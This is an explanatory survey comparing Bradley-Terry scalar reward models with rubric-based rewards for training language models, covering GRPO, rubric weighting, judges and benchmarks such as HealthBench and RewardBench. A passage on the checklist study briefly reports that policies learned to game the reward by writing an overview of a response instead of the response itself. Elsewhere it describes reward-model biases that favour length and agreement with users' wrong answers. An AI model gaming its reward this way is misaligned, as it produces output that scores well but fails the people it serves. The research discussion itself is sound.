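# Bradley-Terry reward models and rubric rewards: does scoring criteria separately improve on one strong preference score?

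## The question and the kinds of reward being compared

A large language model first learns to predict text, then is trained further to make its answers more useful to people. Much of this later training relies on a reward, a number that represents how good a response is and that training tries to raise. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often compute the reward by checking the answer or running tests. Medical advice, essays and everyday conversation can't be checked this way, so the reward has to come from another source.

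The reward commonly comes from a scalar reward model, a network trained on many comparisons between responses. It gives any prompt and response a single number, without reasons. Since 2025, many researchers have instead used rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. A second language model checks the response against the list, and a formula usually turns the results into a reward. Several papers report that training with rubrics produces better models. Researchers still disagree about whether scoring the criteria separately causes the improvement, and whether any improvement remains when the single score is already strong.

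### One prompt, two responses

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards, describes two models' answers to a user who wrote to a medical chatbot, "My baby has a fever." One answer was 10,890 characters long and the other was 5,277.

A scalar reward model would score each answer to the prompt separately. Suppose it gives the long answer 2.1 and the short one 1.4 (invented figures, since the study gives none). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual assumption linking such scores to human choices, a gap of 0.7 means that a person would prefer the long answer about two times in three. The scores don't show whether the long answer did better because of its medical content, tone or length. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length and formatting quirks among the superficial features that preference-based reward models tend to overfit.

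Physicians wrote the two criteria in this prompt's rubric, each worth 5 points. One requires suitable urgency without alarmism, and an emergency referral that is not obscured by verbose or indirect text. The other requires the response to ask for the missing facts that determine whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give conditional advice for the likely cases. A language model grader marked both criteria unmet for the long answer and both met for the short one, so readers can trace the scores of 0 out of 10 and 10 out of 10 to specific criteria.

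Both answers came from models trained on rubric rewards, so this is not evidence that rubrics are better than reward models. The long answer came from a model whose reward added up separate verdicts on a different list of criteria. Its training did not use the two physician criteria that revealed its failure.

### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. It writes responses, a reward scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or a model has marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to build a scalar reward model, which is to copy a language model and train the copy on preference pairs until it predicts which response people prefer. A judge is a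 language model that a developer prompts, rather than trains, to grade responses.

Most experiments with rubric rewards use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy generates several responses to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 become −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67, so the update pushes the probability of the last response up and the probabilities of the others down.

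Under GRPO, the scale of a reward drops out, so a rubric score between 0 and 1 can replace a reward model that ranges from −5 to 5. Only the order and relative spacing of the rewards for responses to the same prompt matter. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore puts variation first among the properties that a rubric reward needs under GRPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt than related methods, because its learning signal comes only from comparing those samples with each other.

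Direct preference optimization (DPO), described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected responses with a simple loss, without reinforcement learning. A rubric can still be used to decide which of two responses is chosen, as in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025).

### Five arrangements

Published work compares rewards of at least five kinds, and much confusion comes from treating them as two.

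A scalar reward model learns from preference pairs and scores responses without stated criteria. A holistic judge also returns one number without a rubric, but it relies on a prompt and on what the language model learned in training. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a holistic judge to rate the overall quality of each response from 1 to 10, then rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

If the same judge receives the rubric but still returns a single rating, the result is a whole-rubric score. The judge determines how much each criterion matters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trains policies on this kind of reward using two judges. Each rates the response from 1 to 5 against the full rubric, and the more confident rating gets more weight.

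With a factored rubric reward, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and a rule rather than the judge combines the verdicts into a total, usually as a weighted sum. When the weights are fixed, a person or a model chooses them in advance. Gunjal and colleagues set theirs by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In the checklist study, a language model proposed an importance between 0 and 100 for every item.

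"Separate" scoring covers two practices here. The heart-medicine study queries its judge once per criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sends the whole list in one query and asks for a true-or-false verdict on each item, so one verdict could influence another. Both count as factored because a formula computes the total.

The weights can instead come from preferences. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a grader model estimates the probability that each of a set of propositions is true of a response, for example that it contains judgmental language criticising the user's request. The researchers then fit the weights on comparison data. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) also learns its weights, using a small network of 609 parameters, but it trains the network to match a ranking by an official total score rather than preferences.

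| | Arrangement | Written criteria | Separate verdicts | Source of the final number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scalar reward model | No | No | A network fitted to preference pairs |
| 2 | Holistic judge | No | No | The judge's overall rating |
| 3 | Whole-rubric score | Yes | No | The judge's overall rating |
| 4 | Factored rubric reward, fixed weights | Yes | Yes | A formula with weights set in advance |
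| 5 | Factored rubric reward, learned weights | Yes | Yes | A formula with weights fitted to preferences |

In any of the three rubric arrangements, a developer can write criteria for each prompt or use one list for all prompts. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of four generic criteria, such as concision and factual correctness, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

### What "rubrics beat reward models" can mean

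The five arrangements can be paired in ten ways, and a headline claim about rubrics and reward models could rest on almost any of these pairs. Most pairs differ in several ways at once. When a factored rubric reward beats a scalar reward model, the two graders have usually been trained differently, are often different sizes, and have different information about the task. The result may be very useful to someone choosing a method, but it cannot show that scoring the criteria separately caused the improvement.

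Some comparisons isolate a single difference much better. Comparing a holistic judge with a whole-rubric score from the same judge measures what written criteria add. Comparing that whole-rubric score with a factored reward that uses the same judge and criteria measures the combined effect of scoring each criterion separately and the rule that combines the verdicts. Changing only from fixed to learned weights tests the weights alone. A scalar reward model is also worth comparing with a factored reward whose weights come from the same preference pairs, since both then draw on the same human judgements, but only the factored reward uses them to weight stated criteria.

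In the field's best-known result, Gunjal and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, over a judge with no rubric. That figure came from their whole-rubric score, which also did better overall than their factored reward. The gain is therefore evidence for giving a judge written criteria, but not for scoring them one at a time.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares a checklist reward with scalar reward models, as its title suggests, but also with a holistic judge given a nearly identical prompt and a judge that rates every response on the same four qualities. The results were not uniform. Skywork, one of the scalar reward models, produced a far better policy than the checklist reward did on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions.

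Surveys have nonetheless generalized from such results. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) write that decomposing instructions into checklist items "consistently outperforms scalar reward models", and cite the checklist study in support. That claim is too strong, given the AlpacaEval result. They are more careful later in the survey, where they report that on tasks where completeness matters, a judge that uses a detailed rubric to make one overall decision can outperform a judge that evaluates each item separately.

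### Most rubrics still end as one number

A rubric judge scores each criterion separately, but those separate scores seldom reach the policy. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the typical rubric reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores, which training then optimises like any other scalar. They also allow for methods that pass on a vector of scores or a preference label. The contrast that advocates of rubrics often draw between a many-sided signal and a single opaque score therefore applies mainly to the judge's output. Chen and colleagues, for instance, describe rubric rewards as preserving feedback on each dimension.

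In the fever example, a response that met only the criterion on urgency would earn 5 points out of 10, and so would a response that met only the criterion on missing facts. GRPO would treat the two alike. Over many samples the policy can still learn how many points each criterion is worth, but it has to infer this from the totals, as it would with a scalar reward model. DPO discards more information, since it keeps only which of the two totals in a pair was higher.

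A few methods keep the verdicts on each criterion separate for longer. Chen and colleagues describe PAPO, which normalises each dimension within the group before combining them, and SRaR, which assigns each criterion to the reasoning step responsible for meeting it. The ordinary weighted sum, though, produces one number, as a scalar reward model does, and differs in how it produces that number. A factored reward of this kind is therefore an improvement only if it ranks responses better or resists exploitation for longer as the policy learns to raise it.

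### Benefits that do not depend on training

Rubrics are also attractive for reasons that don't show whether they improve training. Shan and Shao name interpretability and controllability among the main motives for using them. A developer can read which criteria a response failed. A hospital that wants every answer about a drug to mention its interactions can add a line to the rubric, whereas changing a scalar reward model generally means collecting new comparisons and retraining it. Chen and colleagues stress that scores on separate dimensions show where a model is weak, which a single total cannot do.

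These advantages would hold even if both rewards produced equally good policies, but choosing a reward for them can lead to worse training results. Gunjal and colleagues say their weighted sum is more interpretable, but the whole-rubric score gave them better results, and they leave the choice to practitioners. A team can also train on one reward and audit the finished policy with a rubric.

### What HealthBench and RewardBench measure

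Two benchmarks recur in this literature, and they measure different things. HealthBench grades a policy's answers in 5,000 clinical conversations, using rubrics written by physicians that contain 48,562 criteria by Chen and colleagues' count. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Criteria for undesirable behaviour have negative weights. The score for a conversation is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the positive weights, and the benchmark score is the average over conversations. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that its own judge had an agreement score of 0.62 against physicians' labels on HealthBench's consensus criteria, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

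HealthBench is therefore also a factored rubric. Because it scores responses in the same format as a factored rubric reward, a policy trained on such a reward may score higher partly because the formats match.

RewardBench evaluates the reward model itself. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one that is worse for some verifiable reason, such as a bug in the code. The reward model scores both responses and is correct if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by offering one correct response among four in most of its six domains, which lowers chance accuracy there to 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. The best in the 2025 comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, averaged 84.1.

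A high RewardBench rank is weak evidence that a scalar reward model will train a good policy, though it is the usual reason for calling one strong. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the policies they trained. Malik and colleagues report that their newer benchmark gives a helpful signal for training. The one large exception is that a reward model built on a different model family from the policy can produce a significantly worse policy, even if it scores well.

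## How a Bradley-Terry reward model turns comparisons into one score

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley-Terry model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Every player has a strength, and a player's chance of winning a match is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A player of strength 3 therefore has a 75% chance of beating a player of strength 1. In reward modelling, the players are responses, and a match is one person's choice between two responses to the same prompt.

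### From a preference pair to a score

A language model normally ends in a layer that gives a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a scalar head, which outputs a single number. The reward models in *CRISP* (2026), which build on small Qwen language models, have the usual design. They compute

r(x, y) = w·h + b

where x is the prompt, y is the response, and h is the list of internal values that the network has produced by the last token of the response. Training adjusts the weights w along with the rest of the network. The score has no upper or lower limit.

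The Bradley-Terry model links two such scores to a human choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a gap of any size into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the preference pairs:

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the network scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other response, the gap would be −1.0, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

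Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The strength of this push equals one minus the predicted probability that the chosen response wins, which gives 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. For a pair that the network already ranks correctly by a gap of 4, it is only 0.02. The network therefore learns mostly from pairs that it ranks wrongly or scores closely, an effect that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls "implicit hard-example mining".

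After training, the reward model can score a single response to a prompt without comparing it to another. It does this in one pass, so it takes much less compute to run than a judge that writes out its reasoning.

### Why only differences count

If both scores in the example rose by 100, to 101.2 and 100.2, the predicted probability would still be 0.73, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the scores. The preference data have no effect on the constant b in the formula from *CRISP* because b cancels when the model subtracts one score from another.

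Because people compare responses to the same prompt, the overall level of the scores can also vary from prompt to prompt. If an answer about a baby's fever scores 1.2 and a poem scores 0.5, that doesn't mean the answer is better than the poem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, rather than treating its raw scores as absolute measures of quality.

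None of this hurts training with GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt. A rubric total does have a fixed meaning, since 10 out of 10 means a response met every criterion, but GRPO doesn't use that meaning.

### Scoring text that nobody has compared

Bradley and Terry had in mind a setting where each player appears in many matches. Chatbot leaderboards still work this way. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) cite one with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model.

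Preference data for reward models are far sparser, because each response usually appears in only one comparison. 100,000 responses then give 50,000 comparisons, but estimating a separate strength for each response would take on the order of a million. The policy will also write new responses that nobody has compared with anything.

Reward models avoid this problem by predicting strength from features of the text. Statisticians had used the same idea in sport, where a team's budget or line-up can help predict its strength before it has played. In a reward model, the features are the network's internal representation of the prompt and response, so one comparison between two answers about fever also shifts the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a neural network trained this way recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. Their proof assumes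 a fixed numerical representation of text, a reasonably smooth true reward, and human choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It does not cover text unlike the training data, which a policy may well start to produce under heavy training.

They also argue that the Bradley-Terry formula isn't necessary. If the reward is only used to pick the best of several responses, any score that ranks them correctly will pick the same one. An ordinary classifier can supply such a score by learning to predict whether a single response won or lost its comparison.

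GRPO, however, also depends on the spacing between scores. Suppose one reward scores four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another ranks them identically but scores them 1, 2, 3 and 10. Under the first reward, the third response is above the average of 2.5, so the update makes it more likely. Under the second, it is below the average of 4, so the update makes it less likely. The logistic assumption helps set this spacing, so it can affect training even when it doesn't change the ranking.

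### What the single score absorbs

A person choosing between two medical answers may weigh accuracy against tone and length, but the dataset records only the choice, so the reward model has to infer the trade-off. If annotators usually pick a curt, accurate answer over a warm, mistaken one, the model will learn to give accuracy more weight than warmth. These implicit weights can vary with the prompt, an advantage over a rubric that uses the same weights for every prompt, but nobody can read them or correct one directly.

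The score also averages over people who disagree. If 70% of annotators prefer the first response, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 0.85, whether everyone found the choice close or two camps disagreed completely. Fang and colleagues describe mixture models that give each camp its own set of scores, though these are hard to analyse. *ResponseRank* (2025) recovers some of the lost information more easily, by treating agreement between annotators as a sign of how strong a preference is. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over standard Bradley-Terry training, and matched the standard result with about 30% fewer pairs.

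Scores cannot represent every pattern of preference. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. Weighted rubric totals share this limitation, which critics often raise against Bradley-Terry models, because totals also put the responses to a prompt in a single order.

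Features that merely accompany the preferred response are more worrying in practice. If accurate answers in the data also tend to be longer, the network can lower its loss by rewarding length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for such biases in five reward models, four of them at or near the top of RewardBench 2.

Their length test used school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer averaging 171 words and a padded correct answer averaging 477. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, favoured short answers instead and sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one.

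The reward models also penalised hedging. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right. The five models scored the user's wrong answer higher than the correct one in 24% to 63% of cases.

Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from the network's internal representation, with little change in benchmark accuracy. The same method did not work for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. Some biases in a score are therefore too closely tied to real quality for a simple correction to remove.

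### What makes a scalar reward strong

Benchmark accuracy predicts how well a reward model performs in some uses. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. The same team trained policies with 17 reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. Among reward models that suited the policy, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy started from different fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, or were trained on dissimilar prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe behind a top-ranked reward model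 rather than simply download the model.

One reason for the gap is that benchmarks use responses written by other language models, but during policy training the reward model has to rank the policy's own. Another is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread as the variance of the reward across the responses that a policy is likely to give to a prompt. Low variance slows this training. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold.

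The experiment testing this theory used an existing reward model in place of true human preferences. Five new reward models were trained on its choices, each with a different share of training pairs from the policy itself. The experiment also included a reward with a perfect ranking but very little spread, made by squeezing the true scores together. All the rewards were on a common scale.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
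|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each kind | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. A learned reward model worked better than the true reward for the first couple of passes through the data, but this lead did not last because the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

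After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement, and accuracy on the policy's responses had a correlation of −0.28. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because the comparison covers only a handful of rewards, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow. Among the five learned models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rose together, so it isn't possible to tell from those five which of the two mattered. There is evidence that accuracy matters from another experiment, in which a public reward model with the highest variance raised its own reward the most but was too inaccurate for the policy to improve as much by the true measure.

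These results may not carry over directly to GRPO, because Razin and colleagues ran their main experiment with an algorithm that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, which would largely undo a uniform shrinking of score differences but also magnify any noise in a group whose scores barely differ. Under GRPO, a reward model's usefulness therefore depends on whether score differences within a group reflect real differences in quality.

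A strong scalar reward has high accuracy on current benchmarks, ranks the policy's own responses correctly, and separates their scores clearly. The last two properties depend on the policy, so a team can check them only by sampling responses from the policy it intends to train. If a published comparison with rubrics reports only the reward model's leaderboard position, readers can't tell whether the model has either property.

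### The strongest open models

Benchmark scores can still reveal a weak baseline, but the original RewardBench no longer separates good models from very good ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that gains on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably carry over to seven newer tests. Of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

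RM-Bench and JudgeBench are harder. RM-Bench varies the style of the responses to test whether a reward model still scores the better content higher. In its hardest condition, the wrong answer has the more appealing style. JudgeBench uses difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Random guessing scores 50% on both.

Liu and colleagues trained the eight models that set the current standard for open scalar rewards. Each has at most 8 billion parameters and was trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million curated preference pairs. Fein and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama 3.1 led RewardBench 2. It was also the best scalar model in a June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which supplies the last two rows of the table below.

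| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B (2024) | Scalar | 66.5 | 69.2 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward Llama 8B v0.2 (2024) | Scalar | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| Skywork-Reward Gemma 27B v0.2 (2024) | Scalar | 75.3 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
| INF-ORM 70B (2024) | Scalar | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B (2025) | Scalar | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B (2025) | Scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
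| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | Prompted judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | Judge with criteria and tools | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

An experimental version of the Llama model, which also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed, reached 86.5, 96.0 and 83.4.

The gap between generations is widest in the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024 scored 42.1, worse than guessing, and the 2025 Llama model scored 86.5. Models from the older generation are still common baselines, so a rubric can beat its baseline without beating a strong reward model. The 2024 Skywork Llama model was the most downloaded of the five in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a new 9-billion-parameter model on the older Skywork data and got 42.4 in the hardest condition, almost the same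 as the much larger 2024 model.

Better data accounts for much of the progress. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on their starting model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to outperform the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

Their curation also complicates the contrast between scalar rewards and rubrics. For each pair, a language model listed the qualities that a good response should have and wrote a guideline for choosing between the two. In a test of the labelling process, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the responses raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had the written qualities and guidelines, and 3.2 points under a full protocol that also allowed search engines and other tools. The leading scalar reward model scores responses without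 stated criteria, but it was trained partly on labels from people who had prompt-specific criteria, so matching a rubric reward would not show that written criteria are useless.

The Llama model averages 85.6 on the three benchmarks in the table, nearly matching Skill-RM's 86.2 and beating the prompted judge's 83.9. Both Skill-RM and the prompted judge rely on a language model more than three times the Llama model's size.

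The Llama reward model is much weaker at judging whether responses follow detailed instructions than its average suggests. Chen and colleagues also report results on IF-RewardBench, which tests this ability by correlating a grader's ranking of responses with the correct one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The Llama reward model scored only 0.133, compared with 0.411 for the prompted judge and 0.524 for Skill-RM. A scalar reward can therefore be among the strongest available in general and still be a weak baseline for experiments on following instructions.

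## How a rubric reward is written and computed

A scalar reward model scores a response in one pass. To build a rubric reward, developers have to decide who writes the criteria, how a judge grades each one, and how to weight the verdicts and add them up.

### Where the criteria come from

The simplest source of criteria is the instruction itself. If a user asks for a formal letter of under 200 words, a language model can turn the request into two yes/no questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* warns that such a list may only repeat the instruction. It also tests an alternative in which four small models answer the instruction and a larger model then lists ways such answers could fail.

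The researchers compared the two kinds of checklist by hand on 50 instructions and preferred the failure-based one 56% of the time, against 38% for the extracted one. Failure-based items were much more likely to test only one thing. On FollowBench, a test of detailed instructions, the policy trained with failure-based checklists satisfied every constraint 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the policy trained with extracted checklists and 71.4% for the untrained policy. On InFoBench, a similar test, the two kinds of checklist did equally well.

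A language model writes more useful criteria when it is given a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues gave a model each question with a good reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. The resulting medical rubrics average 7.5 items. A policy trained with these rubrics scored 35.9% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without a reference answer and 34.8% for rubrics written by physicians. With a reference answer, the model therefore wrote criteria about as useful for training as the physicians' own.

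Criteria can also come from preference pairs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*OpenRubrics*, 2025) give a language model a preferred and a rejected response and ask it for criteria that explain the preference. Some criteria are hard rules stated explicitly in the prompt, and others are principles, such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair with the rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the judgment matches the known preference. *CDRRM* (2026) applies a similar filter.

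This method makes rubrics more like the reward models they are supposed to replace. If annotators favoured long answers, a criterion that rewards length could pass the filter. For its medical and science prompts, *OpenRubrics* took preferences from scalar reward models, including a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, so those criteria partly put into words what a scalar model already rewarded. The *OpenRubrics* judge also reads the whole rubric and picks the better of two responses, so its output is not a factored rubric reward.

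Human experts remain the most trusted source of rubrics and the most expensive. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria and also had to assign each one a value between −10 and 10 points. Most training sets are too large for experts to write the rubrics, so models write them.

*Rubricon* (2026) points out that researchers seldom test how well a model's rubrics score responses from stronger future models. This matters for training because training is meant to produce a stronger model. A rubric that lists weak models' mistakes may stop separating good responses from better ones as the policy improves.

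### One list for all prompts, or one for each

A judge can apply Gunjal and colleagues' four generic criteria to any question, but it must already know the right answer to decide whether a response is factually correct. A rubric written for one prompt can include the answer. Its advantage may come partly from the information it gives the judge, not only from scoring criteria separately.

Fixed lists take less compute to use. Shan and Shao note that a fixed list's text is the same in every call, so the judge's software can process it once and reuse the result, whereas it has to process each new prompt-specific rubric separately.

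Some rewards combine the two. In early runs of the checklist study, policies learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added a universal item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. This item covers whether the response addresses the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a suitable tone.

### How the judge reaches a verdict

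Most factored rewards use yes/no verdicts, which are simple to add up but coarse. Four equally weighted yes/no criteria allow only five totals, so responses to the same prompt will often tie, and ties give GRPO less training signal.

Graded verdicts separate responses more finely but are harder for a judge to match exactly. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading framework that accepts yes/no criteria, ordered levels and unordered categories. In a test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy. On four criteria with ordered levels, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Because only one criterion was yes/no, the test can't show that the format caused the difference.

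The framework also lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The developer must then decide whether to skip that criterion, give it partial credit or count it as failed, and each choice produces a different reward.

In the checklist study, the judge scores every item from 0 to 100. Because a single score is noisy, the researchers average 25 sampled scores. Fewer samples worked about as well on two benchmarks but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

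Language models are poor at some checks that are easy for a program, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For items like this, the checklist study has a model write a short program and averages the program's result with the judge's score. Programs can also miss errors. One response to a request for a Spanish translation was a garbled string in several languages. The program gave it full marks, while the judge gave it 0 with the checklist and 100 without it.

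### Setting the weights and taking the sum

The standard factored reward is a normalised weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues write as

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where x is the prompt, y is the response, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A response that meets every criterion scores 1.

Their published example is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), the amount needed to correct the whole deficit. The reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

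Suppose one response works through the formula correctly but never gives the safe dose or explains why treatment should start with a partial correction. Another gives only the safe dose and the reason for it. They score as follows on the rubric's six positive criteria.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Calculation answer | Dosing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | Essential | 5 | 5 | 0 |
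| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | Important | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | Optional | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 22 | 13 | 9 |

The calculation answer scores 13/22, or 0.59, and the dosing answer scores 9/22, or 0.41. But a doctor who relied on the calculation answer would get a dose more than five times the recommended one. The dosing answer shows no working, but it answers the question asked. If the policy produced both, training on this reward would favour the calculation answer.

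The rubric does class the safe dose as essential, which the instructions to the model that wrote the rubrics define as a criterion where, "if missing, the response is invalid". A weighted sum can't express that, because an answer that misses an essential item loses only that item's share of the points and can make them up on other criteria. Some researchers therefore replace the sum with rules that require several criteria to be met together.

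The rubric's seventh item is a pitfall with a weight of −1. It applies to a response that gives only the full calculated amount without mentioning the risk of overcorrection, as the calculation answer does. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the item weights with category weights (1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, from most to least important). They also reworded each pitfall as something a good response avoids and gave it a weight of 0.9. The table below applies these rules to the same two answers.

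| Scoring rule | Calculation answer | Dosing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights, without the pitfall | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Published weights, with the pitfall as a one-point penalty | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Training weights, with the reworded pitfall | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Training weights, with a stricter judge | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The last row changes one verdict, on the step-by-step criterion, whose full wording requires the calculation "before noting the adjusted dose for safety". This wording is ambiguous, so a lenient judge would pass the calculation answer, but a strict one would fail it for never giving an adjusted dose. Under the training weights, that verdict determines which answer gets the higher reward.

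Gunjal and colleagues divide by the total weight to make rewards comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria. This division has no effect under GRPO, because GRPO's updates don't depend on the scale of rewards.

The treatment of penalties affects the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and *Autorubric* both divide a response's total points by the sum of the positive weights only, then raise any negative result to 0. A response with −2 points and another with −8 receive the same reward, so training does not favor the less harmful one. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes HealthBench's own scoring as allowing the score for a single conversation to fall below zero.

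### Separate readings and what they cost

Some judges, such as the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, return a separate verdict for each criterion in a single call. *Autorubric* uses a separate call for each criterion, to keep the assessment of one from affecting the next.

Shan and Shao count one judge call per response for a whole-rubric score, and one call per criterion for each response when criteria are scored separately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trains for 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, which makes 153,600 responses to grade. At 7.5 criteria per response, scoring each criterion separately would take about 1.15 million calls with one judge, and proportionally more with several.

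Judging each criterion in a separate call raises the cost less than it raises the number of calls. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive language models give about 5,000 verdicts on 1,021 responses, once with one call per criterion and once with one call per response. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes, which includes an explanation for every criterion either way.

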